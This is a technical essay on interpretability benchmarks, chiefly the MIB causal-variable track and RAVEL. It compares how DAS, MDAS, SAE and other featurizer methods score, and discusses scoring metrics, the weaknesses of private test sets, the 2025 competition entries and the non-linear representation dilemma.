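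*MIB*'s summary of the results ranks SAE features lowest apart from the full vector. This ranking fits the answer-position results fairly well but not the city results, where the SAE mask outscores the PCA mask for all three attributes in both models. The public SAEs may have more features about geography than about the order of a list. But when two methods both score below the floor, as they do for the country in Gemma-2, the higher-scoring one has not necessarily located more of the variable and may only have disturbed the model less.

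The training loss may explain why a mask trained on the right outputs can score below an empty mask. Suppose that the unmodified model gives its original answer a probability of 0.999 and the counterfactual city's value 0.001, and that a mask can't separate the attributes. Half of the training prompts call for the first answer and half for the second. If the mask copies nothing, the average cross-entropy is ½(−ln 0.999 − ln 0.001), or about 3.5. If it copies enough to give each answer a probability of 0.45, the loss falls to 0.8. But if answers are sampled from the model, expected accuracy also falls, from 50% to 45%, because the model now gives some other answer 10% of the time.

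MIB's other track, on locating circuits, builds a floor into its score. As Arad and colleagues explain, that track measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer when only part of the network operates normally. It calls the result faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers. An empty circuit gets 0 and the whole model gets 1. A similar rescaling of the city scores is

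(accuracy − floor) / (100 − floor)

The next table applies it to DAS, using the midpoint of each attribute's range of random-subspace scores as the floor. Figures for the best layer are in brackets.

| Attribute | Floor | DAS, Gemma-2 | Rescaled | DAS, Llama-3.1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 61.5 | 75 (85) | 35 (61) | 75 (83) | 35 (56) |
| Country | 50.5 | 57 (67) | 13 (33) | 58 (64) | 15 (27) |
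| Language | 55.5 | 62 (70) | 15 (33) | 63 (70) | 17 (33) |

In Gemma-2, DAS scores 6.5 points above the floor for both the country and the language, although its original score is higher for the language. DAS does find the continent more easily than the country, but 11 of the 18 points between their scores in Gemma-2 come from the continent's higher floor. Even at their best layers, the country and language features achieve at most a third of the possible improvement.

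### How feature size and weighting affect the ranking

Larger features generally have higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores, because the intervention copies nothing when the feature is empty and everything when it is the whole representation. If a method can't separate attributes, enlarging the feature raises Cause only by lowering Iso. A better method raises Cause by more than it lowers Iso, at least until the feature holds most of the attribute.

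Each published score covers only one point on this path, and researchers choose that point using Disentangle's equal weighting of the two objectives. This weighting also favors MDAS, whose training loss weights both objectives equally.

The table shows how RAVEL's results for new cities would change under other weightings. If all six attributes appeared equally often and a suite counted plain accuracy, Cause would have a weight of one sixth. The harmonic mean, 2 × Cause × Iso / (Cause + Iso), is low if either score is low.

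| Method | Cause only | Equal weights | One sixth Cause | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 49 | 81 | 0 |
| PCA | 42 | 39 | 36 | 38 |
| SAE | 24 | 53 | 72 | 37 |
| RLAP | 46 | 49 | 51 | 49 |
| DBM | 61 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| MDBM | 60 | 62 | 63 | 62 |
| DAS | 73 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
| MDAS | 57 | 73 | 84 | 70 |

The SAE ranks last by Cause alone. When Cause makes up one sixth of the score, the SAE ranks second among the methods, but making no intervention would beat every method except MDAS. With the harmonic mean, the SAE ranks last again because it changes so few of the answers it should change.

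MDAS's lead on cities is less sensitive to the weights. It outscores DAS as long as Cause counts for less than 71% of the total. For verbs, the threshold is 47%, so DAS is slightly ahead with equal weights but would be slightly behind if Iso counted for a little more. The order on verbs means little, because both methods score close to what a method could achieve without separating the attributes at all. DAS changes 52% of the verb answers it should change and preserves 51% of those it should preserve, while MDAS changes 9% and preserves 90%.

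The right weighting depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's answer about a city's continent may accept some side effects, but someone who claims that a feature represents only the continent needs both the Cause and Iso scores to be high. Reporting the two scores separately, as Huang and colleagues do in their appendix, serves both purposes.

### Attributes that resist separation

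Iso averages over all the other attributes, so it understates RAVEL's failures to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

MDAS's country feature, for instance, has an Iso score of 82.7% on new cities. This score is the average for five attributes, so their percentages add up to 413.5. If the swap left continent, timezone, latitude and longitude at the model's usual 97.1%, these four would contribute 388.4, and the language would have stayed the same only 25% of the time. The percentage for language would be higher if the swap also disturbed the other four. A similar calculation for the latitude feature, whose Iso score is 91.4%, shows that longitude could have changed in nearly a third of cases.

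Such a failure lowers the score more in MIB because MIB uses only three attributes. An intervention on the country has to preserve only the continent and the language, so the language accounts for half of Iso instead of a fifth. If MDAS's country feature preserved the language only 25% of the time, computing its Disentangle score with MIB's three attributes would lower it from 74 to 63. DAS's best layers in MIB score 67% and 64% for the country, which is in the same range, although the models and training differ.

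The five supervised methods may have struggled with these pairs because of limitations they share. Although their training objectives differ, all five select directions or coordinates of one activation at the last token of the city's name, and each uses the same feature for every city. They would all miss the language if the model stores it non-linearly or at another token. Sun and colleagues' HyperDAS has higher city scores, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty can come from the method.

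The other reading is that the model ties these attributes together. Huang and colleagues describe the side effects as seemingly unavoidable "ripple effects", a term from research on editing facts in language models, where changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If the model infers a city's language from its country, RAVEL penalizes even a feature that perfectly isolates the country.

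However, being able to infer one attribute from another doesn't fully explain which pairs are hard to separate. A city's country determines its continent more strictly than it determines its language, yet MDAS largely separated country from continent. Country and language may be harder to separate because their answers are often related words, such as "Japan" and "Japanese". Answers of similar form are also a possible reason for the trouble with latitude and longitude.

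Swaps between two cities in the same country could help distinguish these explanations. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but people mainly speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. Suppose a researcher swaps Geneva's country feature into a prompt about the language of Zurich. A feature that holds only the country has the same value for both cities, so the answer should remain "German". If it becomes "French", the feature also contains information about the language. If the language changes only in swaps between different countries, the model is more likely to be inferring the language from the country. RAVEL appears to leave pairs with equal values out of its Cause score, but they are well suited to this test.

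Timezones are a different case because the changes that DAS's continent feature caused may reflect the wording of the answer as well as the model's knowledge of timezones. Huang and colleagues note that most timezone labels begin with the name of a continent, as "Europe/Paris" does. After an intervention swaps Europe for Asia, the model should, under RAVEL's scoring, write "Asia" when asked for the continent but still begin the timezone with "Europe". A feature that encodes the word "Asia" and makes the model more likely to write it could easily change both answers.

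### Exact answers, logits and probabilities

RAVEL and most of MIB's tasks score an output as right or wrong. CausalGym instead uses the change in log-odds between two answers, which is the same whether calculated from probabilities or logits. The next table compares these scores for four invented swaps that should change the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Before each swap, the model gives "Europe" a probability of 0.90 and "Asia" 0.01.

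| Swap | "Europe" after | "Asia" after | Most likely output | Exact match | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Europe | Wrong | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Asia | Right | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 | the (0.80) | Wrong | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.95 | Asia | Right | 11.4 |

Exact-match scoring gives swap 1 no credit, although its effect is almost the same as swap 2's. If most of a method's failures are like this, its accuracy can be very low even when its feature moves nearly every answer in the right direction. In the carry experiment with Gemma-2, the swap often produced the right preference between two sums but the wrong digits.

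Scoring by exact match also requires deciding how to treat near misses. Besides the 2-degree tolerance for latitudes and longitudes, Huang and colleagues allowed variations in the model's transcriptions of pronunciations when measuring its accuracy. If outputs after a swap had to match exactly, such attributes would look harder to locate than "continent", which has six possible answers.

The log-odds have the opposite weakness. Swap 3 scores much higher than swap 2, although it made the model stop naming continents. The score compares only two words, so it leaves out the 0.80 probability that went to "the". It also has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average, and a method's score can keep rising after the answer has changed. This is how DAS could greatly outscore full copying in CausalGym.

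The probability of the right answer avoids both problems in this example. The four swaps score 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.95, so the first two are similar and the third is a failure. But a swap still scores lower when the model divides its probability between, for instance, "he" and "male", and the score also depends on how confident the model was before the swap. For Iso, the relevant baseline is therefore the probability before the swap, not 1.

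A score can also set a target for the size of the effect and penalize deviations in either direction. MIB does this for indirect object identification, scoring the squared distance from a predicted logit difference. Its circuit track uses both approaches. One measure, CPR, averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better even if the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The other, CMD, averages the distance from a faithfulness of 1, so overshooting counts as an error.

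The choice between CPR and CMD can reverse a ranking. One entry in the 2025 competition discards connections whose effects are positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. On the color questions with Llama-3.1, Arad and colleagues report that this entry does better than an established gradient-based method on CPR (1.22 versus 1.05) but worse on CMD (0.45 versus 0.14), where lower is better.

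## Hidden test sets and public submissions

Researchers usually score their own localization methods on test questions they can see. For MIB, they can also upload a fitted method and have the organizers score it on private questions. A private test prevents some kinds of misleadingly high scores, but a featurizer can still score well by computing the variable itself.

### What an entrant uploads

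Entrants put their submissions in a repository on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. For each causal variable, Arad and colleagues require a trained featurizer, its trained inverse and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. Entrants with a new kind of featurizer also supply Python code to save and load it. If the right token to intervene on varies between prompts, entrants add a script that picks it.

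MIB's example submission contains two short scripts and one folder of trained files for the answer position in Gemma-2. One script, *token_position.py*, finds the last token of a prompt and the letter of the correct option, the two sites the MIB baselines use for the color questions.

The entrant submits a link to the repository. The organizers then load the featurizer, make the swaps on the private test pairs and compare the language model's outputs with the causal model's predictions.

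The private test sets are as large as the public ones, but the city attributes task from RAVEL may not have a private set. Arad and colleagues write that every task has both a public and a private test set, but their table of dataset sizes lists only one for RAVEL, with 1,000 examples, and two for every other task. The BlackboxNLP organizers promised in the 2025 competition instructions to score all entries on private data, but the published results for this track don't specify which test set was used. This matters because the competition's largest gains were on the city attributes.

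### What a private test set can't prevent

With a private test set, entrants can't train on the test questions or adjust a method until it does well on them. The organizers also use the same scoring code for every entry.

Hiding the test prompts helps less when a task has few possible prompts. Each addition prompt combines two numbers below 100 with one of six templates, so only about 60,000 prompts are possible. The training set has 34,400. An entrant could train on every possible prompt without knowing which ones are in the private test. The private IOI test is harder to prepare for because its names and objects don't appear in the public data.

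Entrants can also use their scores to choose the best of several versions of a method, which inflates the reported score just as choosing the best layer on the test data does. If ten versions are each 80% accurate, the best score on 50 questions would be about 9 points too high on average, or less if the versions fail on the same questions.

The script that picks tokens creates another loophole. In the city task, half of the prompts are about an attribute that the swap should not change. A script that reads the prompt could direct those swaps to the beginning-of-text token. The activation there is the same for every prompt, so copying it changes nothing, and the method would preserve the other attributes without separating them from the target. Sun and colleagues hid the attribute's name from HyperDAS to block a similar shortcut. Anyone who read the script would notice this, but a private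 test set alone would not reveal it.

The organizers control only the test. Entrants choose the featurizer's architecture, training objective, training pairs and amount of training, so a higher score doesn't show which of these choices helped.

### The two entries in the 2025 competition

Hirlimann and colleagues submitted the only two entries for causal variables, both extensions of DAS. One adds a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, which transforms the features during training. For an input x, it computes

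h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

W_u and W_d are learned matrices. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other entry, which Arad and colleagues call the orthogonal projection, omits the perceptron and applies only tanh to the features.

A rotation can only form weighted sums of an activation's numbers. Arad and colleagues suggest that the perceptron lets the featurizer combine features in ways that no set of separate directions could.

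The table shows every result for the two entries, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |
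| Answer token (colors), Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
| Answer position (colors), Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| Answer token (colors), Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Answer position (colors), Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The tanh version makes large gains over DAS on city attributes. Relative to the random-subspace baseline, DAS achieves 15% of the possible improvement for country, and the tanh version achieves 39%. The figure rises from 17% to 37% for language and from 35% to 58% for continent. On the color questions, the gains are at most 4 points, too small to be conclusive with 50 questions. The tanh version shows no gain on the carry.

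The perceptron adds little to the simpler change. On the five combinations that both entries cover, the version with the perceptron averages 79.0 and the tanh version 78.8.

These results don't show that the models store city attributes non-linearly. According to Arad and colleagues, the perceptron is used only during training. If the uploaded featurizer is an ordinary rotation, it can represent only what DAS can, and the perceptron just helped training find a better rotation. The entries may also have had more training than the published DAS baseline. Muratore and Mathis's method lost its advantage over DAS on the color questions once DAS had the same amount of training. Running DAS on the city task with the entrants' data and number of updates would test whether extra training explains the difference.

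### How missing results distort a ranking

The track has 26 combinations of task, model and variable. The tanh version covers six of them, and the perceptron version covers seven. Neither has results for Gemma-2, ARC (Easy) or IOI.

A simple average over submitted results would be misleading. The tanh version averages 74.5 over six combinations, and the perceptron version averages 81.6 over seven. The perceptron average is higher because it includes the answer token in Llama-3.1, on which DAS already scores 94, while the tanh average includes the carry, which is hard for every method. Their average gains over DAS on the same combinations are almost equal, at 5.5 points for the tanh version and 5.7 for the perceptron version.

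Counting missing results as zero would be worse. Over the 14 combinations in Arad and colleagues' results, the tanh version would average 32 and the perceptron version 41. Both would rank below full copying, which averages 47.5, even though they outscore it on every combination for which they have results.

*PLOT-DAS*, another public submission, covers 12 of the 26 combinations. PLOT stands for Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport. Optimal transport is a mathematical technique for finding the most efficient way to match one distribution to another. PLOT-DAS uses it to choose layers and token positions, then trains DAS rotations only at those sites. The submission omits all Llama-3.1 combinations and IOI for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. It therefore overlaps with the 2025 entries only on the two color-question variables in Qwen-2.5, which is far too little to rank the three methods.

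The way PLOT-DAS chooses sites also complicates the average over layers. Mueller and colleagues allow a submission to supply a featurizer for each layer. If a submission supplies featurizers only for the layers where they are expected to work, and the average includes only those layers, its score isn't comparable with that of a method tested in every layer. The best-layer score avoids this problem and better suits a method like PLOT-DAS, whose purpose is to find a good site.

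### When the featurizer computes the variable itself

A very flexible featurizer might succeed by calculating the variable from other information in the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine the extreme case, in which the featurizer can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm can then match any neural network perfectly on interchange interventions, under five conditions:

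1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough room to assign separate parts to the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Two-digit addition shows why this is possible. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the counterfactual is 18 + 11 = 29. Each activation is unique to its prompt, so a sufficiently flexible featurizer can identify the numbers, calculate the carry and store it in one coordinate, leaving the rest of the information about the prompt in the others. After replacing the base's carry with the counterfactual's, the coordinates represent "27 + 64, but without a carry", for which the algorithm's answer is 81. By the third condition, some activation makes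 the network output 81, and the inverse featurizer can map the coordinates to it. The swap therefore succeeds even if the network never uses a carry, because the featurizer and its inverse do the arithmetic.

The proof shows that such a featurizer exists, but not that training can find one from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained featurizers of different sizes and measured accuracy on held-out data. The non-linear ones were reversible residual networks, whose steps can all be undone exactly.

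One experiment used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. The network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two and the last two were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With rotations as featurizers, the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the network encodes them differently there. With a ten-layer reversible network as the featurizer, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. The most flexible featurizers also scored above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

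The other experiment used IOI and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The variable was the order of the names, which distinguishes "A and B … A gave to B" from "A and B … B gave to A". Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. But the non-linear featurizer reached 100% accuracy in the middle layer of untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately than with their untrained versions.

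Sutter and colleagues then followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Featurizer | Accuracy during the language model's training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, nearly perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | Close to perfect for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
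| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

With eight layers, a high score is therefore almost no evidence that the model has learned the task. A private test set wouldn't reveal this, because the featurizer also succeeds on held-out examples. Testing on new names, as MIB's private IOI set does, is a stronger check, since a featurizer that relies on particular names should fail.

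In practice, flexible featurizers don't find every variable. In the four-vector experiment, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose variable was the entire first vector, and all types of featurizer stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the reversible network, because further experiments suggested that the information was present in the activations.

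Arad and colleagues cite this work in their report on the 2025 competition. They compare the problem to that of probes memorizing their training data, and call for more controls to check whether an entry found a variable the model uses.

The tanh version did no better than DAS on the carry, which suggests that it is far less flexible than an eight-layer reversible network. Llama-3.1 must have information about both numbers to add them, so a featurizer that could compute variables freely should have been able to construct the carry. The results on city attributes are less reassuring because those attributes require no arithmetic. A featurizer could learn each training city's country, which would help on any test pair with the same cities.

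### Linear featurizers and controls

One response is to allow only linear featurizers, as Muratore and Mathis do. The IOI results partly support this, because the rotation's accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. But the restriction assumes that models store variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to test. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no principled way to choose a point between linear and unrestricted featurizers.

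A linear featurizer can also produce false positives. In CausalGym, DAS found some effect in a Pythia model with random weights. Makelov and colleagues argued that intervening on a subspace can change the output through a pathway the model normally doesn't use, creating an "interpretability illusion". The earlier example in which a swap made gender affect the verb has this structure. Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations researchers would want to accept, and that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their subspaces. Muratore and Mathis still list the problem as a limitation of their linear method. Hiding the test data doesn't resolve the dispute, because an intervention that relies on an unused pathway can work just as well on new prompts.

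Controls are an alternative to restricting the featurizer. A researcher can fit the same kind of featurizer to an untrained copy of the language model, or to arbitrary labels as in CausalGym, and compare the result with the real score. Sutter and colleagues point to similar proposals from research on probes, including reporting how accuracy changes with a probe's complexity. In their IOI experiment, plotting accuracy against the featurizer's complexity would separate the featurizers with one or two layers, whose success depends on the model's training, from the eight-layer featurizer, which succeeds regardless of training.

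MIB's organizers would have difficulty running these controls because they receive a trained featurizer but not necessarily the code and data needed to refit it to an untrained model. They could ask entrants for a second featurizer, fitted in the same way to a model with random weights, and publish both scores. They could start with the color questions, which would take little compute because they have only 110 training examples.

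Another option is to learn the coordinates without labels. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides activation space into regions and finds the main directions of variation within each. Interventions are used only to train the mask that selects among these components, as with sparse autoencoders in MIB. Fitting the components therefore can't reward them for computing the continent or the answer position, although the mask might still select a combination that works by chance.

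### New results and the leaderboard in 2026

MFA outscored DAS on the continent variable and, in Llama-3.1, came within two points of it on the other variables tested. The small gap is notable because DAS trains its directions on the variable itself. MFA also beat the unsupervised baselines in most cases. However, the scores come from MIB's validation data, which entrants normally use for tuning. A score on the private test set would be better evidence, particularly for the color questions, which have only 50 validation examples.

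*From Directions to Regions* describes DAS as the current state-of-the-art supervised method, although both 2025 entries had scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS on the city attributes in Llama-3.1. Muratore and Mathis also compared their method only with MIB's original baselines. Their method already trailed DAS on the city attributes, and in Llama-3.1 it scores 12 to 20 points below the tanh version. On the color questions, the differences are much smaller, and their method is sometimes ahead. It scores 98 to the perceptron version's 95 for the answer token in Llama-3.1, and 75 to its 81 for the answer position in Qwen-2.5.

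The leaderboard stayed open after the competition but remains incomplete. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis noted that it had no entry for arithmetic, even though the competition report includes a carry score for the tanh version. Carry is the only variable on which the tanh version averaged lower than DAS, so someone who consulted only the leaderboard would miss that result.

The 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop, held in Budapest on October 28, ran a Reproducibility Challenge as its competition. Participants chose a published study and tested how well its results held up. The organizers suggested comparing methods with stronger baselines (including random and trivial ones), removing parts of a method to see which matter, and trying other models or metrics. They cited research showing that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized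 networks, and said they welcomed negative results.
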